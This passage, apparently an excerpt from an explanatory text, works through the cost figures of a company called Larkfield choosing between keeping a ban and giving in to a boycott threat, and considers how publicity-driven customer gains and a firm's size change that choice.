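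Even a modest gain in customers could change a company's decision. At a 25% chance of a boycott, refusing costs Larkfield 5.75 and giving in costs 4. If refusing also brought in new customers worth 2, its net cost would fall to 3.75, and Larkfield would keep its ban. That gain depends on publicity, and the first company to refuse probably gets more publicity than the fifth. A small supplier whose refusal gets no news coverage would attract no new customers and could still lose all its contractors.
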